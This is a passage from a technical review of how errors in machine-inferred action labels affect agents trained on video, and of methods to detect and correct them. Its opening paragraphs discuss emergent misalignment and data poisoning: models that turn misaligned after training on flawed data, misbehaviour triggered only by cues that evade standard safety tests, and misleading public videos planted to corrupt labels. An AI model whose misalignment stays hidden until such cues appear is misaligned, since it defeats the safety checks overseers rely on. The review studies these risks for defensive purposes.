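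The training data also differs in form. The chat models learned from an assistant's replies to a user. Lu and colleagues presented their labeled videos as a continuous record of screenshots, thoughts and actions, and used a conversation format only for the clean demonstrations that followed. An agent may therefore be less likely to learn from the errors how an assistant should behave. A policy trained from scratch on Minecraft probably can't become misaligned in this way, because it hasn't learned from text what a malicious character is like.

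The apparent purpose of a bad answer affects what the model learns from it. Betley and colleagues didn't find emergent misalignment when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational reasons. Dubiński and colleagues later found it in a model trained on the same kind of data, but only when the test questions contained cues from the training requests. Similarly, a wrong action might be less harmful to learn from if the invented monologue gives an innocent reason for it, and more harmful if the reason is careless or selfish.

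Misalignment that depends on such cues is easy to miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers in a format that resembled code. By analogy, an agent could pass a general safety test but behave badly in the programs where its training labels were worst.

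Researchers would also have to distinguish bad intentions from lack of skill. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts a change as emergent misalignment only if it appears outside the area of training and isn't just a loss of ability. An agent that deletes the wrong file because it misclicked lacks skill, but that doesn't explain why an agent would correctly identify a file as someone else's and delete it without being asked. Developers could test for emergent misalignment by asking an agent the standard questions before and after video training, both as plain text and alongside screenshots of the programs in the videos.

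People could also cause labeling errors deliberately by publishing misleading videos, since developers train on public footage they didn't make.

### What later training removes and what it keeps

Developers rarely deploy a cloned policy without further training, which can remove errors or protect them. Baker and colleagues improved their Minecraft agent with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item it collected on the way to a diamond pickaxe. They also added a penalty for departing from the cloned policy:

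penalty = ρ · KL(π_clone ‖ π)

The penalty's weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending at about 0.027. The penalty was meant to protect skills the agent would need later but wasn't yet using. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

The penalty preserves the effects of label errors as well as skills. Suppose the cloned policy takes a wrong action 10% of the time in some situation. Reducing this to 1%, and scaling up the other actions' probabilities to match, gives a divergence from the cloned policy of 0.14. Reducing it to 0.01% gives 0.60, and the divergence grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training will therefore suppress the action only as far as the gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

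Errors that interfered with collecting items don't seem to have persisted, or at least didn't matter much. The final agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, compared with 57% for people trying to reach a diamond pickaxe in the same time. But the reward covered only the listed items, so it didn't directly discourage behavior such as damaging a village. Baker and colleagues wanted the agent to imitate the cloned policy where all actions seemed equally valuable, so the penalty for departing from that policy would tend to preserve an error that affected safety but not the reward.

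Lost actions are also hard to recover because reinforcement learning can reward an action only after the agent has tried it. If a cloned policy cancels a dangerous command once in 1,000 opportunities, the agent will have few chances to learn that canceling helps. The reward also has to reflect that benefit. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks may learn not to cancel.

Training on clean data can correct errors, but not always completely. Wang and colleagues reversed most of the emergent misalignment they measured with a small number of good examples. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, the models could pass the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the code data. Lu and colleagues trained their agent on video first and then on clean demonstrations containing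 8 billion tokens of text and images. It ended its tasks correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 59% for an agent trained on the same demonstrations without the video.

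## Detecting and correcting errors in action labels

### Testing by action and by situation

The most direct way to find label errors is to run the labeling model on recordings that include a log of the true actions. The results need to be broken down by action and by situation, because an overall score mostly reflects common actions. Estimates for small groups are imprecise, however. Lu and colleagues had 842 key presses in their test set, enough to measure the detector's 8% recall to within about 2 percentage points. If those key presses were spread evenly over ten programs, the margin for each program would be about 6 points, too wide to reliably distinguish a program where the detector finds 5% of key presses from one where it finds 10%.

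Recording more ordinary computer use would fill these gaps slowly. The test recordings contained about 37 key presses per hour, and only some of those would have been Escape. Developers could instead ask people to perform tasks that require canceling and undoing, in the programs that appear in the videos. Recall measured on these tasks still applies to ordinary use if the situations are similar, but precision doesn't because it depends on how often the action occurs.

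The test recordings also need to resemble the web videos. Lu and colleagues had reviewers watch 10 new YouTube tutorials and estimate what share of the actions the detector found. They estimated that it found about 70%, the same as on the logged recordings. The match is reassuring for clicks, which probably dominate both figures, but reviewers can't count key presses that leave no trace on the screen.

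### Replaying the inferred actions

Developers can also carry out the inferred actions and check whether the result matches the video. *VeriTouch* used this method to compare four labeling models on five robot tasks, such as picking up an egg. For each task, a robot started from recreations of the opening scenes of 10 real recordings and repeated the actions each model inferred. It completed 94% of the attempts with the paper's own model, compared with 84%, 74% and 70% with the others. Each model had 50 attempts, so the best two were 5 attempts apart.

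Replay doesn't require a log of the true actions, and it doesn't flag errors too small to affect the task. It does require the same starting conditions, which are easier to recreate for a laboratory table than for the computer shown in an online tutorial.

Replay misses any error that leaves the visible result unchanged. Clicking "Cancel" closes a dialog just as Escape does, and clicking a link half a second late usually still opens the page. Choosing "Don't save" instead of "Save" also closes the window, so the replay matches the video even though the work is lost. Developers could inspect the file afterward, but the video may not show what the file should contain. Lu and colleagues' manual review had the same limitation.

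### When correct recordings become wrong actions

Errors can also arise when software converts a correct recording into the numbers a model receives. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (Apon, Hasan and Rahman, November 2026) reports an audit of Navigation World Models, a system that predicts a robot's future camera images from past images and the robot's movements. The recorded paths were correct, but the testing code converted them differently from the training code.

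The training code described each movement relative to the direction the robot faced when that movement began, but the test code used the robot's direction at the start of the whole sequence. If a robot turned left by 90 degrees and drove one meter, the model should have received "one meter forward", but in the test it received "one meter to the left". The test code also left out a constant that the training code added to every movement, and the heading changes it computed could jump by a full turn.

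Converting the actions correctly reduced the average error of the model's predicted images by 42%, from 0.240 to 0.139, without retraining. The error measures how different the predicted and real images look, averaged over 150 clips of 16 seconds each. Apon and colleagues also had the model predict five futures for each of 50 clips, one from the clip's own actions and four from the actions in other recordings. The prediction from the clip's own actions was closest to the real future in 15 clips before the correction and in 40 after it. The correction also changed the ranking of five versions of the model, and the one that had seemed best fell to fourth.

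These faults were hard to find and fix one at a time. Both pieces of code gave the same result for the first movement, so a one-step test would have missed the faults. Adding only the missing constant raised the prediction error by 0.048 in a smaller test. The researchers then checked 26 other public code repositories and found five more mismatches, one of which may affect a model's test results. They found that the repair did not measurably improve navigation decisions.

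This error occurred without a labeling model, but labeling systems contain similar conversions. *VeriTouch*, for example, shifts its inferred actions in time before training, because its labeling model's output is closer to the robot's current position than to the next command. A shift of the wrong size would make every label early or late. Developers can catch such conversion errors by passing several known movements, including turns, through each version of the code and comparing the results. Fixing them still leaves the labeling model's own mistakes.

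Comparing images is a weaker test. Apon and colleagues found that delaying the actions by one step raised the image error by only 0.006, while reversing their direction raised it by 0.513. A one-step delay could still make a policy overshoot repeatedly, as in the earlier example of aiming a crosshair. In a driving model that responded weakly to its actions, doubling the commanded distance lowered the image error.

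### Correcting with a confusion matrix

Once developers have measured how often each action receives each label, they can correct for it during training. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, proposed two ways to do so. One extends the two-action correction of Natarajan and colleagues to any number of actions by multiplying the losses by the inverse of the confusion matrix. The other, which worked better in their experiments, adjusts the policy's predictions. If T(i, k) is the probability that true action i receives label k, then:

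loss for label k = −log Σ T(i, k) · π(i | s), summed over all true actions i

The policy π predicts what the person did, the matrix turns this into a prediction of the label, and training compares that prediction with the actual label. When the agent acts, it uses π without the matrix.

In the earlier dialog, people click "OK" 70% of the time, press Escape 20% and wait 10%, but the labeling model marks 92% of the Escapes as "wait". Escape therefore gets 1.6% of the labels and "wait" gets 28.4%. The corrected loss is lowest when 8% of the policy's Escape rate equals the 1.6% share of Escape labels, so the policy learns to press Escape 1.6% / 0.08 = 20% of the time. The other 92% of that rate accounts for 18.4 percentage points of the "wait" labels, which leaves the correct 10% for waiting.

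Dividing by 0.08 multiplies any error in the share of Escape labels by 12.5. If unmeasured false detections raise that share by half a percentage point, to 2.1%, the estimate rises by 6.25 points, to 26.25%. Chance variation grows by the same factor, so the estimate would typically be off by about 16 points with 100 examples of the dialog and by about 1.6 points with 10,000.

Lu and colleagues' results show why false detections matter. Their detector reported 177 key presses, and multiplying by 12.5 gives about 2,200, far more than the 842 in the recordings. Only 71 of the reports (40%) were real, and multiplying those by 12.5 gives about 890, which is close to the actual count. A full confusion matrix includes false detections, but it needs a label for every moment, including "nothing", so developers can't apply it if they keep only the moments at which the detector reported an action.

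The method assumes that errors depend only on the true action. Suppose the labeling model detects 16% of Escape presses in one program and none in another, and people press Escape equally often in both. Average recall is 8%, so developers multiply the number of Escape labels by 12.5 in both. If people press Escape 20% of the time in each program's dialog, the corrected policy presses it 40% of the time in the first program and never in the second. A separate matrix for each program would fix the error in the first program but not in the second, which has no Escape labels to multiply.

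Actions that look alike cause a different failure. If the labeling model gives Escape and "Cancel" the same mix of labels, their rows in the matrix are identical and the matrix has no inverse. Many combinations of the two actions then fit the labels equally well. If the rows are only similar, an inverse exists but magnifies small errors. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing the matrix with one that assumes no errors, which weakens the correction. With an equal mix, the 8% becomes 54%, and the estimate for Escape is 3% instead of 20%. The result is more stable but keeps most of the original bias.

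Patrini and colleagues also showed how to estimate the matrix without clean labels, using "perfect examples" whose true class is certain. For a policy, a perfect example would be a situation in which everyone takes the same action, so any other label must be an error. Such situations may be hard to find for optional actions like undo, and error rates measured in them may not hold elsewhere. In their experiments, estimating the matrix was the weakest part of the method.

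The correction can still help when its assumption is false. It set a record on Clothing1M, a clothing dataset where Chen and colleagues later found that errors depend on the image.

### Comparing several labelers

With several sources of labels, developers can estimate each one's accuracy from how often the sources agree, without knowing any true labels. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues developed this approach in *Data Programming* (2016) for short programs that each label part of a dataset. Their basic model assumes that each program has a fixed accuracy and that the programs err independently given the true class. Training then finds the accuracies that make the observed labels most probable.

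A case with two classes and three labelers shows why this works. If labelers 1 and 2 have accuracies α₁ and α₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = α₁α₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)

With c = 2α − 1 for each labeler, this formula becomes 2 · agreement − 1 = c₁c₂, and the other two pairs give similar equations. Suppose labelers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24. Assuming all three labelers do better than chance, c₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so the first labeler's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third.

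Estimating accuracy from agreement requires at least three labelers, because a single labeler has nothing to be compared with and two give only one equation for two unknown accuracies. Shared errors are more deceptive, because the calculation treats agreement as evidence of accuracy even when the labelers are making the same mistake. This happens, for example, if three labeling models learned from the same contractors and all label the same Escapes "wait". Three copies of a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an estimated accuracy of 100%.

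Users can tell the system which labelers depend on each other, for example because one usually repeats another's labels, but they have to know this already or work it out. Ratner and colleagues' guarantee also requires that the labels contain everything the other data could reveal about the true class. This condition fails when the screen shows that a program is slow and its click labels are therefore less reliable.

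Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built the method into *Snorkel*, a system for labeling text and images, and models trained with it came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labeled datasets. To use the method for actions, developers would need sources that fail for different reasons. For example, an inverse dynamics model infers actions from changes on the screen, while a tutorial maker's speech may mention a shortcut that leaves no visible trace there. Combining such sources would reduce errors particular to one source but not errors that all of them share.

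### Losses that penalize blind agreement

Some training methods are designed to tolerate wrong labels without measuring how common they are. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) adapted peer loss, a method for classifiers, to behavior cloning. The loss rewards the policy for matching each situation's label and penalizes it for matching a label drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. This penalty cancels much of the reward a policy would get from simply favoring common labels.

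With log loss, this gives each action a in situation s the weight:

m(a | s) − ξ · m(a)

Here m(a | s) is action a's share of the labels for situation s, m(a) is its share of the labels in the whole dataset, and ξ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting ξ = 0 gives ordinary cloning. Putting probability on an action with a negative weight lowers the policy's score, so training pushes that probability toward zero.

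This can recover an action that the labeling model usually misses. Suppose a dialog makes up 10% of the data, and people always press Escape to close it and wait everywhere else. If the model mislabels 92% of the Escapes as "wait", Escape gets 8% of the labels in the dialog and 0.8% overall. With ξ = 1, the weight in the dialog is 0.08 − 0.008 = +0.072 for Escape and 0.92 − 0.992 = −0.072 for waiting. The policy therefore learns to press Escape, even though most of the labels in the dialog are "wait".

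The same calculation can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose people always wait in this dialog, but the labeling model mislabels 5% of those waits as Escape and makes this error nowhere else. Escape's weight is 0.05 − 0.005 = +0.045 and waiting's is −0.045, so the policy always presses Escape. No one can tell this case from the previous one by the labels alone. Wang and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that errors depend only on the true action. Their proof covers two actions whose error rates add up to less than 1.

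They also assume that the demonstrator always does the same thing in a given situation. Suppose people close a dialog by clicking 40% of the time and pressing Escape 60%, but clicks make up 70% of all labels. At ξ = 1, the weight for clicking is −0.3, so the policy stops clicking in that situation even though every label was correct. With ξ = 0.2 and Escape at 2% of all labels, the policy clicks about 30% of the time.

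Wang and colleagues tested the method on four Atari games. They recorded agents whose training they had stopped early, at about 70% to 90% of full performance.

| Policy | Pong | Boxing | Enduro | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 15.1 | 67.5 | 150.1 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary cloning | 14.7 | 56.2 | 138.9 | 22.0 |
| Peer loss, ξ = 0.2 | 18.8 | 67.2 | 177.9 | 22.5 |
| Peer loss, ξ = 0.5 | 16.6 | 75.6 | 230.9 | 22.4 |
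| Peer loss, ξ = 1 | 16.7 | 69.7 | 230.4 | 8.9 |

The policies often beat the agents they copied, but the best setting varied, and the strongest penalty ruined performance on Freeway. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gain may have come from making the policy more decisive. Sharpening its probabilities might have had a similar effect. The demonstrators actually took the poor actions, so the test didn't involve labels that contradict the recording.

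Other methods deal with bad demonstrators rather than bad labels. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020) start with a mixture of expert and non-expert play, most of it expert. A classifier learns to separate the two, and the agent, which needs an environment to practice in, improves until its behavior resembles the expert's. The method could remove the influence of clumsy players from a set of web videos. It has no special protection against a labeling model that mislabels experts and beginners in the same way, because the mislabeled actions then look like expert behavior.

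### Training on clean data last

Developers often train on machine labels first and clean ones afterward. Lu and colleagues expected their agent to learn to understand screens from the large, imperfect dataset and to refine its choice of actions using the clean one. The first stage used 26 billion tokens of labeled video, and the second used 8 billion tokens of human demonstrations.

| Labeled video used before the clean data | OSWorld-Verified, 50 steps | AgentNetBench |
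|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 64.1% |
| Half | 13.3% | 68.1% |
| All | 15.7% | 69.3% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 15.8% for the last OSWorld-Verified result.) On that benchmark's 369 tasks, the full set of videos added about 24 successes. This shows that machine-labeled video was useful despite its errors. It doesn't show that the training order mattered, because no agent trained on the clean data first or on a mixture of the two. It also doesn't show how much harm the errors did, because no agent trained on the same videos with correct labels.

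When Baker and colleagues trained their Minecraft policy further on clean recordings of contractors building houses, it made 213 times as many crafting tables. Further training on machine-labeled video of the early game increased the number by a factor of only 2.5.

| Item | After machine-labeled early-game video | After clean house-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 times as many | 7 times |
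| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |

Clean labels may explain part of this difference. Chopping a tree mostly means holding down a button, while crafting requires precise mouse movements in a menu, where small label errors matter more. But the recordings also differed in content. The contractors had ten minutes to build a house, mainly from wood, sand and dirt, so they had good reason to craft early. If the policy started from the 0.19 tables per hour reported earlier, it ended at about 40, compared with 5.44 for contractors in ordinary play. That suggests it learned to make tables far more often than most players need them, which cleaner labels wouldn't explain.

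In preliminary tests, reinforcement learning worked better when it started from the policy trained on early-game video than from the one trained on clean recordings of house-building, so the clean recordings weren't the better choice for every purpose.

Training on clean recordings can correct any kind of label error, including confusion between actions that look alike, but only for behavior those recordings contain. After the second stage, Lu and colleagues' agent still ended its tasks correctly much less often than the agent trained without video. Mixing in clean examples throughout training might protect such behavior better. In image experiments by Arazo and colleagues, guaranteeing some clean labels in every batch greatly reduced the network's errors, which supports this idea.

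### Checking generated robot data

When a model generates the training videos, developers can discard those that break physical rules. The *VeriTouch* generator produces video from two camera views and readings for the touch sensors on the robot's gripper. One check uses a model trained on about 900 human-rated clips to assess whether the video follows the instruction and looks physically plausible. Other checks test whether the video and touch readings show contact at the same time, whether the readings resemble real ones, and whether the force suits the task.

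The team trained four kinds of policy on five tasks, adding as many synthetic demonstrations as there were real ones.

| Training data | Average success |
|---|---|
| Real only | 19.4% |
| Real and unfiltered synthetic | 22.9% |
| Real and filtered synthetic | 33.8% |

For one of these policies, the team also tested the checks separately. The success rate was 33.3% with no filtering, 43.3% with the visual check alone and 51.7% with all the checks.

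These checks take place before the labeling model infers any actions, so they don't examine the labels themselves. They can still prevent some label errors by removing videos that could mislead the model, such as one in which a gripper passes through an egg. They don't catch errors that the model makes on plausible video, and like filtering by confidence, they may remove rare but valid behavior. The 94% success in replay suggests that such labeling errors were uncommon on real recordings. The team didn't replay the synthetic videos, since one of its aims was to avoid replay.

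### Asking for corrections

A person can also correct an agent while it acts. In DAgger, a common method of this kind, an expert labels each situation the agent reached with the right action, and the agent retrains with those labels added. No model has to infer these actions from the screen, because the expert provides them. The labels also show the agent how to recover from its own mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tested the peer penalty on a simulated pole-balancing task with an imperfect demonstrator. Adding the penalty to ordinary cloning improved the result by 18%. DAgger alone did better, and DAgger with the penalty did best, so the penalty may still be useful when the corrections themselves contain errors.

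Human corrections take time and fix errors only in situations the agent reaches. They also replace one group's habits with those of the people making the corrections. The retraining loop of Torabi and colleagues requires no human time, but it also fixes errors only in situations the agent reaches. Developers could instead ask contractors to record the sequences on which the labeling model is least certain.

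### Learning actions from unlabeled video

A labeling model that learns only from a small logged set may do badly on footage unlike it. Latent action methods reduce this problem by also learning from unlabeled video. LAPO+, the method of Morin and colleagues described earlier, learns codes for the changes between frames and then uses the logged set to translate them into actions. For robots, Liang, Czempin and colleagues (2025), in *CLAM*, use continuous codes and learn the translation at the same time:

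1. One network summarizes the change between two observations as a short list of numbers, z. A second network must predict the next observation from the current one and z.
2. At regular intervals, a decoder practices turning z into the true action on the logged set. Its errors also adjust the first network, so that z remains easy to translate.
3. The first network then labels expert video with values of z. The policy learns to predict them, and the decoder turns its predictions into movements.

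The researchers tested this on six simulated tasks, including picking objects from a bin and getting a cheetah model to run. The logged data contained imperfect behavior, and the expert recordings did not include actions.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning the logged set | 0.24 |
| Ordinary machine labels | 0.28 |
| LAPO | 0.13 |
| CLAM | 0.83 |
| Cloning expert recordings with true actions | 0.87 |

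CLAM performed almost as well as training with true labels. The ordinary labeling model scored low, probably in large part because it had learned only from imperfect logged behavior and then had to label expert movements. LAPO's codes come from a fixed list, which suits playing games with a few buttons better than controlling robot joints.

The codes summarize whatever helps predict the next observation, including changes the person didn't cause. If a video is playing in another window, or another player walks past, part of the code may describe that instead of the person's action. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nikulin and colleagues, which found that training with a small share of true actions made the codes more useful despite such distractions. CLAM also trains with true actions, but its tests used one robot and one task at a time and didn't focus on distractions.

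Latent actions don't help distinguish actions that have the same visible effect. Pressing Escape and clicking "Cancel" produce the same change and so get the same code, and the translation of that code still depends on the logged recordings. CLAM's decoder doesn't take the screen as input, so it would translate the code the same way in every program. It also minimizes squared error, so if two different robot movements shared a code, it would output their average, which may not match any movement actually made.
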